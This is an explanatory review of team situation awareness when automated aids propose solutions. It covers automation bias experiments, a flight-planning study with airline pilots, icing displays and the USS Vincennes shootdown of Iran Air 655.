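# Shared situation awareness when an automated aid proposes a solution that operators can check

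## Situation awareness in teams and what comparing solutions can achieve

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term entered research through aviation in the 1980s and has since spread to other fields. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted more studies on driving (600) and on health care and medicine (572) than on aviation (428).

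Much of the work that demands situation awareness now involves automated aids. An aid proposes a solution, such as a route for an airliner, a manoeuvre for a ship or the classification of a radar contact, and leaves the decision to a human operator. Some aids explain their solution and show the underlying data so that operators can compare the proposal with their own judgement. Designers hope that this comparison will keep operators aware of the situation and help them catch the aid's mistakes, but operators have accepted wrong proposals while correct information was on the same screen.

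### Team awareness and shared awareness

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. She divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. A pilot reaches the first level by reading the fuel gauge, the second by realising that the fuel will not cover a diversion, and the third by foreseeing the need to land within forty minutes. The levels need not occur in strict order, since what a person expects to happen also directs where they look next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research needs, cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance.

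Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is narrower. It is a common and correct understanding of the parts of the situation that two or more members need to understand.

A couple driving through an unfamiliar town illustrates the difference between shared awareness and team awareness. She drives and he navigates. She needs to know the car's speed, the distance to the lorry in front and what is in her mirrors. He needs to know where they are on the map and which roads are closed. Both need to know which exit to take, so their shared awareness concerns the exit. Suppose they correctly agree on exit 14, but she starts to change lanes without noticing a motorcycle in her mirror. Their shared awareness is intact, but their team awareness is poor because she lacks information her job requires.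 This is true even if he has seen the motorcycle but hasn't told her, because information must reach the member who needs it. Poor shared awareness, however, always means poor team awareness. If they have different exits in mind, at least one of them is wrong about something their own job requires.

### Where awareness is

Researchers disagree about where situation awareness is located. Endsley places it in the minds of individuals. In this view, a team's awareness depends on what each member knows, and researchers can study it by identifying what each role requires someone to know and assessing how much of that the person in the role has grasped. Displays, conversations and shared training help give each member the information their role requires.

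*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) instead treats awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. Its example is a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. The device measures the level of toxic gas, compares it with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the meter, recognises a risk to himself and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The crew does the right thing even though the commander never reads the meter and nobody describes the whole situation to anybody else.

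Stanton and his co-authors conclude from cases like this that members of a system hold different but compatible views, and that designers should not always want them to hold the same view, because their purposes differ. Each part of the system needs to pass on what its neighbour can use. The researchers therefore define awareness as knowledge that is active for a specific task within a system, with some of that knowledge in people and some in devices.

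*State-of-Science*, a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applies the idea to the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, leaving the automation without a valid speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand why it had disconnected, what control inputs they needed to make or that the aircraft had stalled. The system view starts with the ice and follows the missing information from one component to the next, rather than starting with the pilots' confusion, as an analysis of their thinking alone would.

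Nancy Cooke and her colleagues treat team cognition as interaction, something a team does by exchanging questions, reports and corrections. The National Academies cite a 2006 paper by Gorman, Cooke and Winner as the model built on team processes. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) summarises a later paper by Gorman and colleagues, in which the essential point is that information goes to the right team member at the right place and time. Two crews whose members know the same things could therefore differ in team awareness if a warning comes a minute too late in one of them.

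The evidence does not settle the matter. In *Distributed Situation Awareness*, a thesis in the tradition of Stanton and Salmon, Sorensen found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good task performance, and that the more effective teams communicated more. The second finding would be equally consistent with Cooke's account. In their later review, Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model to fit the problem, which is sensible but leaves open what awareness is.

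The choice affects whether a machine can share awareness with a person. If awareness is a state of a human mind, a machine strictly speaking has none to share, and its display can only help or hinder the person who reads it. The National Academies otherwise use Endsley's definitions, but they expect an AI teammate to need its own situation model, covering the task, its human teammates and its own limits. They want that model to agree with the human's on whatever both need. They use "self-awareness" to mean only that the system tracks its own performance, without implying that it is conscious.

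The distributed account treats the machine as having awareness in a weak sense, in that the gas analyser holds information relevant to the context. The review by Stanton and colleagues acknowledges that this claim is particularly controversial and names Endsley among those who dispute it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, largely side with the distributed view. They propose a framework in which the human and the AI each have their own cycle of observing, updating a model and acting, with a further cycle for the team. In Cooke's account, a machine contributes to team awareness to the extent that it sends and receives the information the work requires at the right time.

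Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people. In their view, these systems have a range of responses narrower than the range of situations they meet, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no feedback resembling pain or pleasure to signal that things are going badly. The argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. Its premise about reasoning describes the technology of a particular time and may not hold for machines in general.

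A modest notion of shared awareness is enough when an operator can check an aid's solution. The aid has inputs, an interpretation of them and a forecast, and the operator has an understanding of the same things. The two can match or differ, and either can be wrong, whether or not machines have minds. Stanton and his co-authors allow that awareness may overlap for brief periods in distributed work. One such period is when an operator compares a proposal with the data.

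### A proposal that the operator can check

The arrangement has four steps, and a route planner in a car contains all of them.

1. The raw data stay visible. The driver sees the map, the traffic on each road and the closures.
2. The aid proposes a solution, in this case a complete route.
3. The aid explains it: the motorway is shorter, but an accident will add twenty minutes.
4. The operator compares the proposal with his or her own assessment and accepts, changes or rejects it.

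A navigation aid that shows only its answer gives an instruction such as "turn left in 300 metres". If the instruction seems odd, the driver cannot tell whether the aid has information about an accident or has an outdated map, and must decide whether to follow it based on how reliable the aid has been in the past. If the aid also shows its data and the reason for the instruction, the driver can see on the map that the accident is on the opposite carriageway and stay on the motorway.

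People and machines also draw on different sources of information. The National Academies see a large opportunity for mismatches because humans and AI have different sensors and interpret what they sense differently. A mismatch can be useful to an operator who notices it. The driver may know about a street festival that is not in any database, and the aid may have data on a road closure that the driver has not heard about.

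In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency concerns what the system is doing now and will do next, and she holds that it supports situation awareness best. Explanation is mainly retrospective and helps people build a general understanding of how the system works. An operator who must decide within seconds needs to know, before deciding, the reason for the proposal and its expected outcome. Even a good account of the aid's methods will mostly help with later decisions. Researchers define levels of transparency, from the aid's actions through its reasoning to its projections.

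### Automation bias

Even with all four steps in place, the operator may not compare anything. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it in the 1990s, distinguished two errors it produces. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information from other sources.

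Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and six times it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

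Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives; only one participant obeyed none, and 23 per cent obeyed all six. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it answered 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those who worked alone. The aid itself scored 88. Although their instruments were perfectly accurate, the students with the aid performed almost exactly as well as the aid did, gaining from its correct announcements and repeating most of its errors.

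The students underestimated the aid's reliability, which is evidence against the idea that they trusted it too much. They put it at about 82 per cent, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently doubt an aid and still rely on it if checking takes attention and the aid seems to be handling the task.

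Skitka then tested remedies in an experiment with 144 students. Neither a second crew member who shared the monitoring nor the word "verify" added to each directive made a difference to either error. Students obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false directives with ordinary instructions and 3.31 when told that they must verify, a difference too small to count as an effect. Students who were taught beforehand about the two errors and how to avoid them obeyed 2.59, which was a real improvement, but the training left omissions unchanged.

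The participants were students doing a simple task in which failures were rare. Because the aid gave no reasons, the results cannot show what an explanation would have added, but they do show that visible, trustworthy raw data are not enough.

Operators may make commission errors because they stop looking at the data once they have a directive, or because they look, see the contradiction and discount it. The difference matters to designers because better data displays will do little for operators who never look at them, while those who look but defer to the machine may need a reason to take the contrary reading seriously.

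Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the problem largely as one of attention. It links automation bias to complacency, the poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working. Operators become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices and are hard to reduce through training. Skitka's partial success with commission errors is consistent with that.

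Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". With an aid that proposes solutions, over-reliance means accepting a wrong proposal when the operator could have known better, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one that was better than the operator's own. Correcting one can easily produce the other. For example, operators who grow suspicious of every proposal will catch more of the aid's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

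### Measuring awareness

Experimenters need to measure awareness separately from decision quality to find out whether an aid leaves operators better informed. Fang and colleagues list the main measures used in aviation research: questions asked while the simulation is frozen, questions asked while the task continues, and self-ratings afterwards.

The best-known freeze method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions at all three levels, such as where the other aircraft are, which of them is a threat and which will enter the sector next. Comparing the answers with the simulator's record gives an objective score. The method requires a simulation that can be stopped, and it interrupts the work. It also tests memory. An operator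 who knows where on the screen to find an altitude may never memorise the number, and the missing answer is scored as a gap. From the distributed point of view this may not be a gap, since the display holds the number and the operator knows how to get it. The review by Stanton and colleagues makes the related point about expertise that the better a person's mental representation is, the more economical it tends to be.

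The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate, after the task, the situation's demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S), so it falls when demand exceeds supply. SART is inexpensive and works outside the laboratory, but people cannot report what they have missed. An operator who has overlooked a ship on a collision course may feel well informed, and a fluent explanation from an aid could strengthen that feeling without adding to what the operator knows.

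An experimenter can measure shared awareness by asking two team members the same questions and counting how often their answers agree. The experimenter must also check that the answers are accurate, because two people can hold the same false belief. Assessments of these methods differ somewhat. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded around 2000 that there was broad agreement on what shared awareness is but no generally accepted objective way to measure it. Two decades later, the National Academies described the objective measures as well developed, at least for human teams.

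### One hundred decisions

A good awareness score does not guarantee good decisions. An example can show how much comparing solutions could improve them at best. An aid and an operator face the same 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, such as threat or no threat. The aid is right in 80 and the operator, working alone, in 70. Their errors are assumed to be independent, meaning that the aid errs at the same rate whether the operator is right or wrong.

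Both are then right in 56 decisions (0.8 × 0.7 × 100). Only the aid is right in 24 (0.8 × 0.3 × 100), and only the operator in 14 (0.2 × 0.7 × 100). Neither is right in the remaining 6.

When the two agree, there is nothing for the operator to settle. The result depends on the 38 decisions in which they disagree. Let p be the share of the 24 in which the operator adopts the aid's answer, which is correct, and q the share of the 14 in which the operator adopts the aid's answer although it is wrong. A low p is under-reliance and a high q is over-reliance. The number of correct decisions is

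56 + 24p + 14(1 − q).

| How the operator settles disagreements | p | q | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows it three times in four, whoever is right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 77.5 |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Follows it in 90 per cent of the 24 and 40 per cent of the 14 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 86 |
| Always recognises who is right | 1 | 0 | 94 |

When p equals q, the formula reduces to 70 + 10p. The operator then follows the aid at a fixed rate regardless of the case, and the score lies between 70 and 80. The more often the operator refuses the aid's answer, the further the score falls below the 80 that the aid achieves alone. Someone who gets an answer without data or reasons, and knows only that the aid is usually better, is roughly in this position. The aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent, so an operator with no other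 evidence should follow it every time.

Complementary performance, in which operator and aid together do better than either alone, requires a score above 80. Under the formula, this happens only when the operator rejects fewer right proposals than wrong ones. An operator who rejects half of the 14 wrong proposals gains 7 correct decisions, so the team beats the aid only if the operator rejects fewer than 7 of the 24 right ones. The visible data and the explanation therefore have to help the operator tell right proposals from wrong ones. If they only make operators more willing to accept proposals, p and q both rise and the team's score moves towards 80, while greater scepticism in general lowers both and moves the score towards 70.

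Even with perfect discrimination, at most 94 of the 100 decisions can be correct. In the other 6, the operator and the aid are both wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same one. Comparing their answers cannot distinguish these 6 decisions from the 56 in which both are right. Agreement is still useful, since 56 of the 62 agreed answers, about 90 per cent, are correct, but finding the 6 errors takes a fresh look at the data or a source that neither of them used. Comparison helps a little more when there are many possible answers, as in the choice of a route, because two wrong solutions may differ and so prompt a second look.

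The aid's errors and the operator's are probably not independent. A faulty sensor misleads both if both rely on it. Some cases, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, are hard for both. An operator who sees the aid's proposal before assessing the case independently may also talk themselves into accepting it, and their apparent second opinion then partly repeats the aid's.

If the aid is still right in 80 of 100 decisions and the operator in 70, but shared errors rise from 6 to 12, both are right in 62 decisions, only the aid in 18 and only the operator in 8. The best possible score therefore drops from 94 to 88. The two agree more often, in 74 decisions, but only 84 per cent of the agreed answers are correct. If shared errors rise to 20, the operator is wrong every time the aid is wrong. They then agree in 90 decisions and are right in 70 of those, or 78 per cent, slightly below the aid's own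 80 per cent. The best possible score is also 80, so comparing the solutions, however carefully, cannot improve on following the aid.

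## Airline pilots and a route-planning computer

An airliner seldom follows its original flight plan exactly. Storms grow where nobody forecast them, traffic holds the aircraft at a low altitude, or an airport closes. The pilots then work out a new route with air traffic control and the dispatcher, who plans the airline's flights from the ground. They weigh safety, fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort, and often more than one route is defensible.

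In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) used this task to study how a computer-supplied plan affects people's own planning. They gave each of thirty airline pilots one of three versions of a planning tool, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, all with access to the same weather data.

### One tool in three versions

The Test Bed had two colour monitors. The left one showed a map of the United States with the aircraft and its possible routes, on which the pilot could overlay radar, fronts, clouds or winds, either current or forecast for an hour later. The right one listed the legs of a route with the altitude and turbulence on each, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. The simulated aircraft had the speed and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757, according to *Enroute Flight Planning*, Smith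 and McCoy's 1991 progress report to NASA.

In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times. The constraint version also let pilots set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools, but it also displayed a proposed route as soon as a case began, before pilots had formed their own view. For this proposal, the computer always searched for a route to the original destination with no turbulence or precipitation.

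Ten pilots used each version. All thirty were men from major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. After about an hour and a half of training, each worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The experimenters told those with the automatic version which constraints the computer had used, and that they could accept its route, keep the original or develop their own. These pilots could see the data and had a complete proposal with a short reason for it, but the reason did not include the computer's assumption that the forecast was certain.

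### Where the proposals helped

In Case 2, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The southern cell looked smaller, which made a southern detour attractive, but that route had headwinds, while the northern detour had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south. Their routes used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraint version went north, and so did all ten with the automatic version.

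Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map and so missed the headwinds. Seven of the ten pilots with the constraint version did not open it either, but most of them ended up on the better side because the computer had searched for an economical route. Scoring only their decisions would have overestimated their awareness of the situation.

In Case 1, a storm blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, and all thirty pilots decided to pass north of it. Eighteen of the twenty who had a search function or an automatic proposal took the computer's route, which bent tightly around the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did so, and six stayed farther north.

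Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to how pilots had to sketch routes. A pilot who built a route leg by leg reached a point where he could either turn towards the destination or continue north of the storm. To choose, he zoomed in on the map, saw how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Pilots who were given a finished route mostly judged it on the national map, where it looked fine.

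Both northern routes were reasonable, so taking the tighter one was not an error. Sketching also had a drawback, since two pilots left the original route too late and wasted fuel. But drawing a route had prompted pilots to think about uncertainty, which reviewing a finished one mostly had not done. The researchers had predicted such an effect in general terms but had not noticed that it would arise in Case 1, an oversight they compare to the behaviour of the pilots with the automatic version.

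### The route between two storms

For Case 3, the researchers chose weather to make the computer propose a bad route. The flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on its way to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest was directly on the planned route. The aircraft could climb only to 33,000 feet. According to the forecast, the storms would move north and slightly east.

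When its limits were set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer found an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged around the aircraft. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense cell, so even a small forecasting error could have mattered, and the computer made no allowance for one. If a pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer instead found a western route, which was the better choice.

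One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraint version and four of the ten with the automatic version.

The record of one pilot who used the automatic version shows how this could happen. He first compared the computer's proposal with the original route, before looking at any weather. He then studied the weather and sketched a western route of his own. When he checked that route, he found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet along the last third of the flight, so he dropped it and took the computer's. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route after all.

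A pilot with the constraint version had a similar difficulty. He asked the computer for a route, received the eastern one, and sketched a western alternative that also had moderate turbulence. He raised the altitude of the affected leg and tried to find out what was causing the turbulence. He then looked again at the eastern route and the weather, and drew a second western variant. He finally chose his first western route, accepting that he might have to modify it as the weather developed. Both pilots had considered an eastern and a western route and found turbulence on the western one, but this pilot tried to fix the problem, while the other discarded the route.

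Several pilots with the automatic version noted the proposal, generated a western route, found turbulence on it and returned to the proposal. Layton and colleagues think these pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion, a shortcut psychologists call elimination by aspects, instead of comparing the two routes as a whole. They think the pilots then accepted the proposal by default because they saw no other plausible alternative. The pilots showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather around the eastern route was.

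Turbulence was also a poor criterion for comparing the routes, because the computer had chosen the eastern route to avoid it and almost any other route would look worse. The eastern route's weakness was that it depended on the forecast, and the pilots had to recognise this from their own knowledge of storms.

Layton and colleagues deny that these pilots accepted the proposal blindly. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version had generated flight plans for at least two substantially different ways around the weather, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route must have been among them.

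| Pilots out of ten who explored more than one class of route in detail | Sketching | Constraint | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The figure of nine may make the automatic version look slightly better than it was, because its users started with an eastern plan on the screen and had to produce only one more, while sketching pilots had to draw both. Users of the automatic version still clearly did some checking, but it did not protect all of them.

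For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. It does not identify the step at which a pilot's reasoning went wrong, which a designer needs to know. The word does fit the result, however. Smith and McCoy report that in the debriefing, the four pilots with the automatic version judged the route a very poor choice, so they could see what was wrong with it but had not done so when it mattered.

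Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion from the computer. He decided one leg at a time and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. He turned east to avoid storms that the forecast placed south of Pueblo, Colorado, although the current weather map showed none there. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

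### What ten pilots in a group can show

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, which are too small to establish that the design was the cause.

One of the ten pilots in the sketching group and four of the ten in the automatic group chose the eastern route, a difference that is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, p = 0.30). If the version made no difference and the same five pilots would have chosen that route anyway, chance would divide them between the groups at least this unevenly about 30 per cent of the time. Pooling the constraint and automatic versions gives seven pilots out of twenty against one out of ten, which is also not significant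 (p = 0.21). With one of the ten sketching pilots choosing the eastern route, seven of the ten in a comparison group would have had to choose it for the difference to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the true rates are 10 and 40 per cent, an experiment would need more than thirty pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these counts, but they do report that the groups' final routes differed significantly in Case 1 (at the 0.004 level) and Case 2 (at the 0.044 level). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a computer's proposals change which route pilots choose, but much weaker evidence about how many more pilots will accept a dangerous route.

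The count for the constraint version also changed between reports. In December 1991, when data collection was nearly complete, Smith and McCoy gave preliminary figures of four out of ten for the automatic version, one out of seven for sketching and none out of nine for the constraint version. The published count is the same for the automatic version but is three out of ten for the constraint version. One additional pilot cannot account for that increase, so either the researchers reclassified some of the earlier choices or the preliminary figure was wrong.

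The fixed order of the cases may also have mattered. Pilots with the automatic version had seen two good proposals before they reached Case 3, and they might have examined a bad one differently had it come first. Because there was only one bad proposal, the results cannot show how often pilots would catch other kinds of error, such as a route based on outdated weather.

The pilots' recorded reasoning is more informative than the counts. It shows pilots weighing a real alternative and then returning to the proposal, which would not have been visible in a larger sample without think-aloud records. But the researchers inferred from what the pilots said and did that the pilots had not considered uncertainty, and a pilot may consider something without mentioning it.

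Over the same period, the group ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a report with almost the same title as the study of pilots. Dispatchers were an obvious second population to study because they share responsibility for route changes. The researchers asked when the computer's suggestions improve or worsen dispatchers' planning, and how the suggestions change their thinking. They also asked how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan and find a suitable one. The significance calculations above cover only the pilots.

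### Brittleness and the person in the loop

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the situations its designers planned for and fails in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, attribute brittleness to the designer's inability to anticipate every scenario. They describe the usual "safety valve" as keeping a person in the loop who uses his or her own knowledge.

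A designer can also leave a weakness in a system knowingly. In their 1991 report, Smith and McCoy write that designers may overlook a type of situation, misjudge how the program will respond to one, or make a mistake in specifying the program. They may also accept an imperfect program because they lack the time or technology to do better. For this last reason, the Test Bed did not account for the uncertainty in forecasts. Its designers knew this and used Case 3 to see whether pilots would compensate.

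Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version did compensate, so the human check worked more often than not. But Smith and McCoy regard "keep the person in the loop" as a principle of very limited value, because people are fallible too and generate solutions slowly. The southern detours in Case 2 support this view. Whether a proposal does more good than harm depends on how often each kind of case arises and how serious an error is. Several extra minutes in the air matter little compared with flying between two severe storms, but a computer may save those minutes on many flights for each time it proposes a dangerous route.

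Layton and colleagues suggest a design between having pilots sketch their own routes and having the computer propose a single one. The computer would work out the best route of each class, for example one north and one south of a storm, and the pilot would choose between them. Since neither route would be the default, pilots should go back to the weather data to decide. They also suggest an alert when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or a program that does not propose such routes. They did not test these ideas, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the proposed routes and miss a better one.

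Later researchers have tried to display the uncertainty. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes an experiment on how well people use estimates of the cumulative weather risk along a flight path to evaluate routes. Such an estimate would directly address the omission in Case 3.

Case 4 gave a further reason to let pilots keep their own planning tools. It involved a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. The northern detour was slightly quicker, but the storm was moving slowly northeast. Ten of the thirty pilots went south, accepting three more minutes and about 2 per cent more fuel for a greater margin of safety. Seventeen went north, and three kept to the original route at a different altitude. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. An operator who rejects a proposal in such a case may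 simply have different priorities from those built into the computer.

### Stating the condition or commanding an action

The pilots in the route-planning experiment had time to draw several routes, but a pilot dealing with ice on an aircraft may have to decide much faster. Deters, Dimock and Selig describe two emergencies: ice on the tailplane can make the nose pitch down without any command from the pilot, and ice on the wing can make the aircraft roll. In *Wing versus Tail Stalls*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, ATPMBA (2003) recounted advice from a safety seminar that the pilot should pull back on the yoke for a tail stall and push it forward for a wing stall. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other will therefore do the opposite of what is needed.

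Pilots often have little information about ice on their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey answered by 386 regional airline pilots, 93 per cent of whom detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit, and ice is harder to see in the dark. The team was developing a system to infer the effects of ice from the aircraft's behaviour, and needed to decide what to show the crew.

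Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two types of display for dealing with in-flight icing. The status display showed where the ice was, and the pilot decided how to respond. The command display showed the pilot what to do. Nine pilots flew with the status display, nine with the command display and nine with neither. Each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls. There was ice on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and none in four. The information on the displays was correct 70 per cent of the time. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

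Correct information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but wrong information left them worse off than pilots who had no aid. According to Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with an aid that gave correct information, and 89 per cent with an aid that gave wrong information.

At these rates and 70 per cent reliability, the overall stall rate would be 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 per cent, which is worse than the 30 per cent without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the unaided rate. This assumes that the two stall rates stay the same as the aid improves, but pilots who learn that an aid is usually right may follow it more readily and stall even more often when it is wrong.

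The percentages combine the two displays, so they do not show how much performance differed between them. Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A likely reason is that the pilot can compare a status display with the feel of the aircraft. If it shows ice on the tail, the pilot can consider whether the shaking fits. To check a command to pull back, the pilot must first work out which diagnosis it is based on, while the aircraft is close to stalling. With nine pilots in each group, though, the size of the difference remains uncertain.

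Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They found that the benefits of status displays were more robust and that these displays were apparently less vulnerable to automation bias. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, leave more room for commands. A command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if the action is sometimes wrong. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall close to the ground fits both cases, since the pilot must act immediately and may not survive a mistake.

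## Air defence crews on USS Vincennes and at Patriot batteries

Each pilot in the route-planning experiment worked alone with the computer, but in a warship's operations room many people share one system and get much of their information from what others tell them. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was a fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had recorded a civilian flight in a steady climb.

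Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

### Seven minutes on Vincennes

Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which tracked ships and aircraft by radar. An operator could select an aircraft and read its course, speed, altitude and range on a small screen at his console. Four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers showed every track as a symbol on a map, but they could not show altitude.

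The crew had to work out what type of aircraft Aegis was tracking, because Aegis did not determine this itself. They relied partly on "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. All aircraft can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is military.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and they had received warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. One of the ship's guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor.

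| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator notes a Mode III reply |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | One operator recalls having reported a descent |
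| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The tactical information coordinator recalls 11,000 feet at 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | One operator recalls hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 06:54 | 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | The coordinator recalls 10,000 feet and falling, others 6,000 to 8,000 |
| 06:54 | 8 (impact) | 13,500 | Several recall about 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The identification as an F-14 began with a real signal. The identification supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, and his IFF indicator was set to listen for replies from that area. The listening area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground and attributed its code, Mode II-1100, to the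 airliner. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

The tactical information coordinator, whose job was to keep the others informed about tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. By then another operator had labelled the symbol on the large screen "F-14". Everyone who looked at the screen saw the label, but they could not see that it was based on a single momentary reading.

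The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or that he may have mixed up the two figures on his console. Someone who took miles for thousands of feet would have seen the aircraft lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. This matches the rate of descent the coordinator reported, according to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the investigation. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The true altitude at 12 miles was about 12,000 feet, so confusing the two figures would not have produced an obviously odd altitude. The confusion does not explain why an operator recalled a descent between 25 and 20 miles, when the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were far apart.

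Memory errors may have added to the discrepancy. The tapes show that 33 seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner was at 7,800 feet and falling towards the sea. Fogarty believes one supervisor who remembered 7,800 feet had seen this later reading. Some of the recollections in the table may therefore describe what people saw after the missiles hit rather than what they reported before the captain fired.

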